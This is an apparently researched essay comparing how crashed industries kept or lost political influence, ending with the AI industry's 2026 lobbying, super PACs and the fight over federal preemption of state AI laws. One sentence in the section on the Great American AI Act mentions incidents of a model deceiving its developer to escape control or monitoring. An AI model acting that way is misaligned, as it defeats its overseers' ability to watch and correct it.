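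Despite the threat of crypto money, Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat seeking re-election that autumn in a closely divided state, voted no. So did Gallego and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, both of whom the industry had supported in 2024.

In November, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, a Republican who is leaving the Senate in January, was still pressing for the CLARITY Act. She argued that it closed a loophole on tokens that worried Democrats, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). EconoTimes' *Crypto Bill Stalemate Adds to Democrats’ Oversight Agenda* (2026) described the bill as stalled. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and supporters will have to start again with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

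### Rules without a law

The agencies began acting before the bill failed. In September 2025 the SEC adopted general standards that let exchanges list many new crypto funds without a separate decision on each. In December an exchange supervised by the CFTC began trading crypto itself, rather than futures, for the first time. That month a federal bank regulator also gave several crypto companies conditional approval to run national trust banks, which can hold customers' assets but generally do not make loans.

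After the Senate vote, banks and crypto exchanges looked to the SEC and CFTC for the guidance Congress had not provided, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). Agency rules are easier to obtain than a law but also easier to reverse. PYMNTS points out in *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) that financial institutions must decide how much to invest under rules that later administrations, courts or legislation could change. The industry had already benefited from such a change when Atkins reversed Gensler's approach without any change in the law.

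### The 2026 elections

The industry's super PACs spent money on 100 seats in 2026. White counts $125.5 million for Republicans, about 74% of the total, and $45 million for Democrats. In 2024, Fairshake's two party-specific affiliates spent about 63% of their combined total on Republicans. The comparison is rough because it leaves out what Fairshake spent in its own name, but the industry seems to have moved closer to the Republicans just before Democrats won both chambers in November 2026.

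The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran in a special election for the Senate seat JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Two years earlier, Fairshake had claimed credit for removing Brown from the Senate. The industry spent more than $64 million supporting the Republican, Jon Husted, and opposing Brown, but Brown won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this the most the industry has ever spent on a race, and nearly five times what it spent on any other in 2026.

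The industry also lost Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. In Alabama it opposed Shomari Figures, a Democrat it had helped to elect in 2024, but he won again. Its one victory in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where Fairshake's committees spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. Osborn was challenging Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who sits on the Banking Committee.

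Fairshake presented the elections as a success. Its spokesman told the newsletter Crypto in America that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races of Fairshake's network by how close they were.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All races, Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 won |
| Clear or likely favourites, White's count | 74 of 74 won |
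| Competitive races, White's count | 10 of 18 won |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 won |
| Share of the $154.5 million that backed losers | About half |

White's figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, almost the same as Fairshake's. The small difference may be due to a few results that were still uncertain when she published. In Fairshake's total, a safe seat counts as much as Ohio. The industry's super PACs spent about $150,000 each on 26 seats. Those seats were a quarter of the total but received only about $4 million, or 2% of the spending.

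Ten wins in 18 competitive races is about what coin tosses would give. The record was better in primaries. If only one of the ten wins came in a general election, the other nine came in 14 primaries and runoffs. White also reports that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million spent on competitive primaries backed winners. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign advertising works better in primaries. But the industry spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Democratic Senate primary, and she won the primary and then the seat.

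As in 2024, the result in Ohio followed the national swing, so it does not show how well the ads worked. But few politicians study advertising effects, and Brown's return gives them less reason to fear Fairshake. White argues that much of the group's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. The Senate vote suggests that this fear had already weakened before the election.

### Dependence on one president

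Some of what the industry gained through Trump will outlast his presidency. The SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance and cannot sue them again over the same conduct, although it could sue over later conduct. The GENIUS Act will remain in force unless Congress repeals it, and until January 2029 a repeal would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The agencies' new rules are easier to undo, because the next president can appoint people to rewrite them.

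The same alliance with Trump makes new laws harder for the industry to win. The CLARITY Act needed votes from at least seven Democrats, and Trump's crypto income gave every Democrat a reason to oppose it that had little to do with token regulation. Crypto companies could compromise on the bill's terms for exchanges or rewards, but only the president could agree to limits on his family's business.

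The industry still has Democratic allies. Christian Menefee of Texas, Adrian Boafo of Maryland and Jasmine Clark of Georgia all won House primaries with its support, and most of the 78 Democrats who voted for the CLARITY Act in 2025 had received little of its money. Its super PACs also have money left. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, put their total funds at roughly $260 million, which would leave about $90 million for the next elections.

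## What the coalitions that lasted had in common

Crypto companies spent more on the 2026 elections than on the 2024 elections and still lost their main bill, so spending can rise while legislative success falls. The older industries' records are just as uneven. The table compares all six industries on the five measures for the years after their crashes. The last column shows the time from when prices began to fall until the next major law the industry wanted was passed, or the next one it opposed was repealed.

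| Industry | Money spent on politics | Access to officials | Old laws kept | New laws won | Unwanted rules blocked | Years to next major legislative win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | No full record; US lines kept paying lobbyists | Up to 132 directors in the Commons | US land grants | Private Acts for British lines; no new US subsidies | British state purchase; US state rate laws | 5 (US, 1878); no clear date in Britain |
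| Radio | No total; trade group stayed active | Friendly contacts at the commission | 1927 licensing system | Communications Act | Reserved channels for non-profit stations | Under 5 (1934) |
| Utility holding companies | Up to $5 million in 1935 | Help in the House, none from the president | Lost the freedom to own scattered systems | None for decades | Only softened the break-up law | 63 (1992) |
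| Internet companies | Lobbying rose every year to 2004 | Seat on a White House council | Section 230, tax ban, most lawsuit limits | Permanent tax ban | Lost on stock options | Under 2 (2001) |
| New telecom carriers | Bankruptcy cut off many contributors | An FCC majority in 2003 | Lost cheap leasing | None | None of importance | Never |
| Crypto | $133 million on 2024 races, $170.5 million on 2026 races | Friendly heads of the SEC and CFTC | Had few to keep | GENIUS Act but not CLARITY Act | A tax-reporting rule | Under 4 (2025) |

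Some figures in the last column depend on the choice of event. Crypto companies waited less than three years if the count starts with FTX's bankruptcy. The internet companies' early win was the renewal of a tax ban that was due to expire in 2001, and they waited until 2016 for a permanent one. British railways have no clear date because they gained mostly from Acts for single lines and from governments leaving powers unused.

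Railways, radio and the larger internet companies kept most of their influence. Crypto companies lost much of theirs and then gained more than they had before. The utility holding companies and the new telecom carriers lost theirs, so a good explanation has to show why the other four industries kept or regained influence and these two did not.

### Money, other profits and physical networks

The new telecom carriers are the best evidence that a coalition needs money left after a crash. The regional telephone companies could pay for years of litigation, while creditors controlled the bankrupt carriers' spending. The utilities count against this explanation, because they had plenty of money in 1935. Senator Black estimated that they spent $5 million on lobbying, which is roughly $115 million in 2024 prices and not far below what crypto's three committees spent on the 2024 races. The western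 American railroads, by contrast, went bankrupt repeatedly and still kept allies in Congress.

Companies with other sources of profit can keep lobbying while the new business is in trouble, as Microsoft, Intel and Cisco did for the internet industry after 2000. But AT&T also had an older business, long-distance calls, and it lost the fight over leasing and was then taken over. Crypto is a different kind of exception, because Coinbase and Ripple, whose businesses depend on it, supplied more than half of Fairshake's money for the 2024 election. Outside profits seem to matter much less once prices recover.

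A physical network gives many people a reason to care about an industry even after its shares collapse. British trains kept running after the 1840s, and the number of railway directors in the Commons grew. But voters who depend on a network will defend the service and may not care who owns it. Power stations stayed in use throughout the 1930s, yet Congress could break up the utility holding companies without cutting off anyone's electricity. The telecom networks also survived, and the regional companies bought the largest challengers.

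### Both parties, ordinary savers and rivals

Two votes on crypto show the value of support in both parties. The GENIUS Act moved forward in the Senate when 18 Democrats backed it, and the CLARITY Act stalled when none did. The 1935 fight over the "death sentence" for utility holding companies counts against this explanation, because many Democrats in both chambers opposed the measure and the president still got most of what he wanted. The explanation is also partly circular, since winning votes from both parties is part of what political influence means.

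Losses among ordinary savers can make a crash more dangerous for an industry, but they do not always. Roosevelt made use of the anger of Insull's shareholders. The internet crash also hit ordinary savers, through their retirement accounts, but Congress responded with a law against accounting fraud and left the laws specific to internet companies almost untouched. A saver with a retirement fund had no single company to blame. Savers who still own shares may even take the industry's side, as many utility shareholders did when they wrote to Congress.

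A rival industry did the most damage to the new telecom carriers, whose opponents owned the wires they needed. Radio is the best counterexample, since broadcasters won in 1934 even though newspapers resented losing advertising to them. Banks had a mixed effect on crypto. The day before the Senate vote, PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) described the fight as centred on crypto's involvement with banks, yet the bill would have failed even with every Republican vote. Rivals can also be allies on another issue. Ferguson and colleagues point out that banks and stablecoin issuers both strongly oppose a central bank digital currency, because it would compete with both.

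The crashes of 1929 and 2000 each hit one industry that kept its influence and one that lost it, so comparing industries within each crash removes some of the differences between periods. In both industries that lost influence, customers could keep their service without the companies that lost. Local utilities could supply electricity without a holding company above them, and the regional telephone companies could serve their challengers' customers. In radio, which kept its influence, reformers wanted to take channels from stations that millions of people listened to.

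This explanation works less well for the railways. A British government could have bought the lines and kept the trains running, but none did. It also fits crypto badly, since most voters would hardly have noticed if the exchanges had closed in 2023.

### Public attention and named culprits

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues instead that business influence depends on whether voters are watching. He studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, so managers usually got the ones they wanted, because they could lobby better than their opponents and legislators deferred to them. Culpepper considers these advantages, not campaign donations, the real source of managers' influence. He concludes in the last chapter that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means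 how much the public cares about an issue.

The fight over stock options fits this account. In 1994 it was a technical dispute about accounting, and the Senate overwhelmingly backed the companies. After the crash it became part of a public argument about executives' pay, which Culpepper's book treats as an example of "noisy" politics, and the companies lost. British railway companies resisted compulsory safety equipment for years but could not stop the law that followed the Armagh accident. Crypto's committees kept their issue quiet by leaving it out of their advertisements. The CLARITY Act became harder to pass once it was tied to the president's family income, which voters could understand without knowing anything about tokens.

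Radio is the hardest case for Culpepper's theory. Listeners were complaining loudly to Congress in the early 1930s, and the broadcasters won anyway. One possible defense is that listeners were angry about advertisements while the Senate was voting on the division of channels, but someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a narrower issue that the public was ignoring. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to measure attention before the outcome, for example by counting news stories.

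Both sides can also try to change how much attention the public pays to an issue. FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) reports that later studies extending Culpepper's work found that salience is not inherent to an issue. The utilities raised the salience of their own dispute in 1935, when they urged shareholders to write to Congress. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper accepts that companies have learned to fight more of their battles in public. The article also stresses that business is weaker when it is divided. It cites Scott James's research on Britain after the 2008 crisis, where each large bank worried about its own problems once the government had clearly decided to impose structural reforms. The original theory explains less about disputes such as the one over telephone leasing, where both sides were businesses and few voters were watching.

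Scandals can draw public attention to an obscure subject. Hail, Tahoun and Wang's *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* identified more than 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal in 26 countries over two centuries. Across the whole sample, the yearly average rose from 4.2 scandals and 2.4 episodes of regulation between 1800 and 1969 to 33.1 and 14.7 between 1970 and 2015. In a summary, *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, Hail and colleagues describe a cycle in which scandals also follow earlier reforms, which makes them doubt that the new rules serve the public well.

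In the podcast interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, explain how a scandal might lead to a law. The scandal reduces a complicated subject to a simple story about wrongdoing, which makes it politically damaging to side with the company. With Jae-Hee Jung, they tested part of this in *Banklash*, using survey experiments about bank scandals in six countries. Lee told Grossmann that in their studies, reading published news about real scandals raised support for regulation fairly consistently across countries and industries. Stories focused on individual victims raised support no more than a plain account of what the company had done.

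The Dodd-Frank Act is Culpepper and Lee's main American example. In April 2010 Republican senators were using a filibuster, a delaying tactic, to extract concessions on the bill. On April 27 Senator Carl Levin questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for 11 hours about emails in which staff disparaged investments that the bank was selling to clients. The filibuster collapsed almost overnight, according to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book. They argue that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it had become too embarrassing.

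Of the six industries, the utilities, with Insull and Hopson, best fit the culprit explanation, and crypto counts against it. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty but disagreed about why FTX failed. In a survey soon after the failure, 31% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation, according to Prospect. The figure was 42% among Democrats who had first heard the news from a left-leaning source and 12% among Republicans who got their news from a right-wing source. Culpepper told Grossmann that left-leaning outlets had stressed weak rules, while right-leaning ones had stressed Bankman-Fried's moral failure and his donations to Democrats.

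Coffee argues that reform needs a clear villain. It also seems to need voters who agree on the rule that would have stopped the villain. Otherwise the rest of the industry can condemn the culprit and carry on as before.

Prospect doubts that scandals can still produce that agreement, because news audiences have split and Culpepper and Lee's best examples are at least ten years old. A more recent example is California, where the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data, helped push the state to pass a privacy law. In 2020 voters approved a stricter version that legislators may strengthen but not weaken. This restriction is the reverse of Romano's sunset clause and was designed to prevent the gradual weakening that Coffee describes. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and technology companies have promoted weaker ones in other states.

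### Crashes as turning points

The economist Carlota Perez expects crashes to lead to new rules for reasons broader than any one scandal. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) divides the history of capitalism since the 1770s into five technological revolutions. Each begins with an installation period of two or three decades, in which lightly regulated finance pays for new infrastructure, a bubble forms, and wealth becomes concentrated. In the United States, the richest tenth of families received nearly half of all income before both the 1929 and 2008 crashes, compared with about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

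The crash then exposes the unfair gains and the fraud. Politicians face anger from people who were left behind and pressure from the winners to change nothing. If governments restrain finance and support production, a "golden age" of two or three decades follows. Otherwise, the recession drags on. Perez suggests that resistance to Roosevelt's New Deal helped prolong the stagnation of the 1930s.

The break-up of the utility holding companies fits Perez's account best, because Congress and the SEC removed a layer of financial owners and left the producers of electricity in business. Britain's railways count against it. She dates the railway panic to 1848 and the start of the Victorian boom to 1850, but Parliament did little to restrain the companies between those years, and the government abolished its separate railway department in 1851. Radio went through the same crash as the utilities,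 but its rules barely changed. After the crypto crash, the industry itself wanted the main new law.

Perez's theory concerns whole economies, so a single industry that escapes new rules does not refute it. The theory is also hard to test because the turning point has no fixed length. In 2012 Perez wrote that the world was still at the turning point that had followed the crashes of 2001 and 2008. In 2025 The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* reported her view that corporate concentration, populism and climate change had brought the world to a new turning point. The technology newsletter Stratechery instead treats the dot-com crash as the turning point and the next two decades as the golden age, which would mean that internet companies reached their golden age with few new rules specific to them.

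Perez and Coffee also differ on how long the rules that follow a crash should last. Under Coffee's regulatory sine curve they erode within years, while Perez expects the new institutions to support decades of growth. The utilities law, which lasted seventy years, is closer to Perez's account, while the early retreat from Dodd-Frank is closer to Coffee's.

### Persisting, returning and inheriting

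"Survival" can mean three things. A coalition persists if roughly the same members keep working together while prices are low. It returns if it weakens in the crash and recovers when prices do. New companies inherit its influence if they benefit from the laws, trade groups and staff of older companies that have faded or failed.

Radio is the clearest example of an industry that kept its influence. The broadcasters won the 1934 Act while RCA's shares were still worth a small fraction of their peak. The British railway interest also persisted and grew, although individual companies disappeared. Microsoft and the other large software and equipment companies kept lobbying through the internet crash, which fits Kerr and colleagues' finding that established lobbyists rarely stop.

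Crypto is the only clear example of an industry regaining political influence after a crash. Most of the money for Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, arrived after prices had begun to recover, so its success is weak evidence about an industry whose prices stay low for ten years. The coalition had also changed, because its largest donor before the crash was in prison and some of the companies that had opposed the bill he had backed were now leading the campaign.

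Google and Facebook inherited Section 230, and the telephone companies came to benefit from the ban on taxing internet access. The SEC had dismantled the great utility holding companies of the 1920s before the 1992 and 2005 laws passed, so those laws helped later companies, such as Berkshire Hathaway. The 63-year wait listed for utilities in the table therefore does not mean that one coalition lasted that long.

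Staff are harder to trace than laws. Merlin Aylesworth moved from the utilities' trade association to NBC, but he did so in 1926, before the crash. TechNet is better evidence of continuity, since it kept lobbying after many of the companies it had represented were gone.

If an industry's influence depends on prices, its opponents may have only a few years to pass a law. But if later companies can inherit that influence, the failure of today's companies will not end it, because any law that stays on the books will still be there for the next ones.

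### The limits of six cases

These six industries are a small and selective sample. All of them left products that people still use or trade, which is partly why historians and journalists kept following them after their crashes. An industry whose product disappeared would probably have lost its lobby too, and would be missing from this comparison. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often influence survives. The explanation based on physical networks is also hard to test, because none of the six industries had a network that people abandoned.

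Older speculative industries could widen the sample. Perez's list begins with Britain's canal mania, which ended in the panic of 1793. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018) examines ten financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century and finds that governments consistently loosened regulation during booms. But Dagher chose the most infamous episodes, so that sample also has a selection problem.

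With so few cases, some explanations will seem to work by luck. Suppose an irrelevant yes-or-no trait has an even chance of matching the outcome in each of the six rows. The chance that it matches at least five is

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64, or about 11%

because there are six ways to miss exactly one row and one way to miss none. With seven such traits, if they are independent, the chance that at least one matches five or more rows is

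1 − (57/64)⁷ ≈ 56%

An explanation that fits five of the six industries is therefore not impressive by itself. The cases are also not fully independent, since radio crashed with the utilities and the internet companies crashed with the telecom carriers.

The money column is the least comparable across industries because campaign finance law has changed. Better disclosure also makes recent industries look more politically active than older ones. Crypto companies had to report their gifts to super PACs, while most of what is known about spending by railways and utilities comes from scandals and official inquiries.

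## The AI industry's political coalition in 2026

The AI industry modelled its campaign organisation on crypto's and used some of the same staff and donors. When AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, AI companies were spending more on lobbying than ever, and many had good access to the White House. They still had not achieved their main aim, a federal law to override state AI laws, and they disagreed about how strict the rules for the most capable models should be.

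### Who is in the coalition

AI companies need chips, electricity and buildings as well as software, so their coalition covers more industries than crypto's did. Its richest members include the hyperscalers, the very large cloud computing companies that build most AI data centres. Some companies belong to more than one group in the table. Google, for example, builds data centres, designs chips and develops models.

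| Group | Examples | What it mainly wants from government |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Power and permits for data centres, tax breaks for research, one set of national AI rules |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Government contracts, freedom to train on copyrighted work, federal rules of varying strictness |
| Chip makers | Nvidia | Permission to sell abroad, especially to China, and fast data-centre construction |
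| Venture investors | Andreessen Horowitz | Light rules for the companies they own |
| Data-centre builders and local allies | Developers, construction unions, officials who want the tax revenue | Planning permission, water, grid connections, local tax breaks |

These aims can conflict. Nvidia wants to sell its chips to China, while Anthropic argues for strict limits on exports. Data-centre builders mostly face local disputes that a national AI law would do little to settle. In Utah, the proposed Stratos data centre became an issue in a Republican congressional primary because of its size and water demand. The incumbent, Blake Moore, stressed the project's importance for national security but said local people should have a say over water, and he won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

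### Lobbying and access

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. A record $37.2 million of that came in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

The reporters searched disclosure reports for words such as "chatbot", "GPU" and "robotics". Lobbying firms do not have to split a client's fee by issue, so the total includes some work on other subjects. It leaves out what companies spend on in-house lobbyists and includes spending by the industry's opponents, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid more than $1 million and wants to protect its members' copyrights.

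AI lobbying fees kept growing in 2026. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first three months, 36% more than in the same months of 2025. That implies about $39 million for early 2025, which is higher than the supposed record at the end of that year, so the two analyses must have used different counting methods, and their totals do not form one series. Both show growth of more than a third in a year. More than 100 of the clients were hiring lobbyists for the first time. Some had no particular law in mind and wanted to sell AI tools to the government or find out what rules were coming.

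Companies' own reports are a better guide to how much each one spends because they cover all their federal lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The watchdog group POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

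Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules than most of its rivals, spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million. The industry's total lobbying spending is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is resisting regulation.

The coalition's access to President Trump has been good but uneven. Technology executives donated millions to his reconstruction of the White House's East Wing, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. The administration cancelled Biden-era safety restrictions and approved sales of advanced chips to China. Trump had campaigned on deregulation, so he might have done most of this without the gifts. Anthropic fared much worse than other companies. Oprysko reports that the administration moved to designate it a national security threat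 and barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models.

### Leading the Future

The industry's largest campaign network, Leading the Future, began work in August 2025. *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists its first backers as the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network announced more than $100 million in funding and promised to support candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not. Fortune (2025) reported that it chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first states.

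The network follows the structure of Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. A lead committee passes money to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, started in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. The network's non-profit group, Build American AI, runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Such a group may praise or criticise a candidate by name without disclosing its donors, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat".

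Many of the people are the same too. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and once worked for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces several more links through that firm:

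- Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, used to be a vice president there.
- Jill Barclay, the legal president of Build American AI, was a managing director there. She was also treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto.
- Logan Dobson, a vice president at the firm, ran Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates on their support for the crypto industry. Build American AI has a questionnaire for candidates that could serve the same purpose.

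Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, also took part in early conversations about repeating for AI the campaign he had helped design for crypto.

The super PACs in the network raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together, so four people supplied about 93% of the money. The donor base is even narrower than Fairshake's, which also included Andreessen and Horowitz as major donors.

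The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings show only about $51 million going to the super PACs in 2025. The other $74 million of the 2025 total would have gone mainly to Build American AI, whose accounts are not public, so outsiders cannot check the amount.

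Even the super PACs' filings may be incomplete. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants tighter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had paid suppliers through shell companies. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says the super PACs did this to hide how they spent their money.

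### Meta's committees and Public First

Meta runs its own campaign and concentrates on the states. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* counts more than $65 million in at least four Meta super PACs. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, is run by Republican and Democratic consultants and supports state legislators friendly to the industry. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, justified it to Quartz by citing a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". State legislatures have passed most AI laws, and a few million dollars is a large sum in a legislative race.

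The opposing network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stronger safety rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, lead its party committees. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, Public First's money comes mainly from Anthropic. The company gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC.

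*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions on condition that the money not go to elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the non-profit gave nearly $10 million to Public First's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter. Either the condition covered only some of Anthropic's gifts or the super PAC's money came from other donors, and the non-profit does not have to disclose which.

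At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left, while Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC that quarter, so some OpenAI staff were funding opposition to Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president had helped to fund.

### The fight over state laws

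Both networks want a federal AI law, but they disagree about preempting state laws. Leading the Future wants one set of light national rules that would override the states. NOTUS calls the industry's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws. The companies argue that a developer cannot sensibly follow fifty different rulebooks for one model. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so a ban on state rules would leave almost nothing in their place.

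In 2024, California came close to enacting a strict law, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some severe harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after an opposition campaign led, according to Transformer, by Andreessen Horowitz. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state legislators then moved from liability to transparency. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensively trained ones, to publish their safety plans. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties.

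| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House puts a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill | The bill passes by one vote |
| June 2025 | A Senate committee makes broadband money for states depend on accepting the moratorium | The bill goes to the full Senate |
| July 1, 2025 | Senator Marsha Blackburn proposes removing the moratorium | The Senate removes it, 99 to 1 |
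| Late 2025 | Republican leaders try to add preemption to the annual defence bill | They drop it after opposition from both parties |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | The Justice Department forms a team to sue states |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish the Great American AI Act, a draft that would override some state laws | Critics object to the preemption |
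| July 2026 | They introduce the narrower FRONTIER Act | Some critics of the draft welcome it |

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains why senators tied the moratorium to broadband grants in June 2025. Senators can pass a budget bill with a simple majority only if its provisions mainly affect spending or taxes, and the tie to grants made the moratorium more likely to qualify. The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. A compromise between Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, had collapsed, and Cruz and other supporters voted for removal because the provision was going to lose.

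Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, Trump's order of December 2025 told officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered burdensome. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won, Axios reported.

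### The bills before Congress

The Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages, would have imposed duties much like those in the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft broader than the state laws in requiring companies to report some dangerous incidents even if nobody was harmed, but narrower in not requiring them to report a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring.

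The dispute was about which state laws the draft would preempt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that state rules on chatbots and companion apps would survive, but that three state laws on frontier developers might not. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also praised parts of the draft and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

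Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded to the critics by introducing the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists two more sponsors from each party. According to Policy Gradients, the bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. Capitol Releases shows that Fathom, a group that promotes independent testing of AI, and the Alliance for a Better Future both praised the bill.

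*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The industry's main aim was to override stronger state laws, but none of the three would do so.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
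|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Not yet introduced | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models do to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

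Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Any of the three would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Real limits or convenient rules?

OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Two years later, OpenAI's president was funding a network that opposes strict regulation, while Anthropic funded the opposing side.

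On the first reading, Anthropic wants real limits. Its founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and the laws it supports would bind Anthropic itself. It also accepted political damage, since its relations with the administration were already poor. The donations from Google and OpenAI employees support this reading at least for individuals, who had little to gain commercially from stricter rules on their own employers.

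Citation Needed notes critics' suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that would benefit its business. A company that already publishes a safety framework can comply cheaply with a law requiring one, while a less prepared rival has to catch up. Carney (2026) argues more broadly in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the industry has no need to capture regulation because big companies created it. This is close to Stigler's view of regulation as a barrier to competitors.

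The existing laws fit Stigler's theory only partly. Their heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up could enter the market without meeting them. A licensing system with no such threshold would be a stronger barrier to entry. The sceptical reading also applies to Leading the Future, because a light national law that cancels stricter state laws would suit its donors. The best test of a company's motives would be whether it keeps supporting a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors, but few such cases exist yet.

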